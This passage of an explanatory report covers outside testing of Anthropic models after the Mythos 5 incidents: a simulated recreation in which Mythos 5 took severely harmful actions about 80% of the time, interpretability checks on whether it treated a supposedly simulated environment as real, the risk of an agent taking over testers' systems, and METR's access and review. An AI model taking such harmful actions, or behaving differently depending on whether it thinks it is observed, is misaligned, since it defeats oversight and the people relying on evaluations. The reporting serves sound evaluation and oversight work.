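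These substitutes also have limits as evidence. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for real systems, and nobody could safely run the same comparison on the open internet.

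### What testers can't see through an API

API-only access keeps the weights out of reach of an agent that takes over the testers' environment. The model's answers can still help someone train an imitation, though having the answers is much less useful than having the model itself. This is one reason to limit and monitor API use.

API access is enough for most tests of what a model can do, but it is less useful for working out why a model did something. In Anthropic's own investigation, for example, researchers examined Mythos 5's internal activity at 234 actions where the model had described its environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), one tool detected signs that the model was representing the environment as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations, but testers who had only the model's text couldn't have looked for it. They also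 can't fine-tune the weights freely to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

Developers can avoid sending model weights to outside testers by having them work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only organization with the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

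This arrangement keeps the weights on Anthropic's systems, but it makes the testers insiders whose accounts need the same protection as employees' accounts. It also makes their findings harder for others to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

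### The METR review

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

METR doesn't appear to have published this investigation by mid-November 2026. Two of its other publications are easy to confuse with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's August report. METR's November assessment concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that assessment is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

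AISI also planned a METR review of its own case but had not settled the scope when it reported the incident. The detailed account of the Irregular cases still comes mainly from Anthropic, which has changed its explanation once. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of that run.
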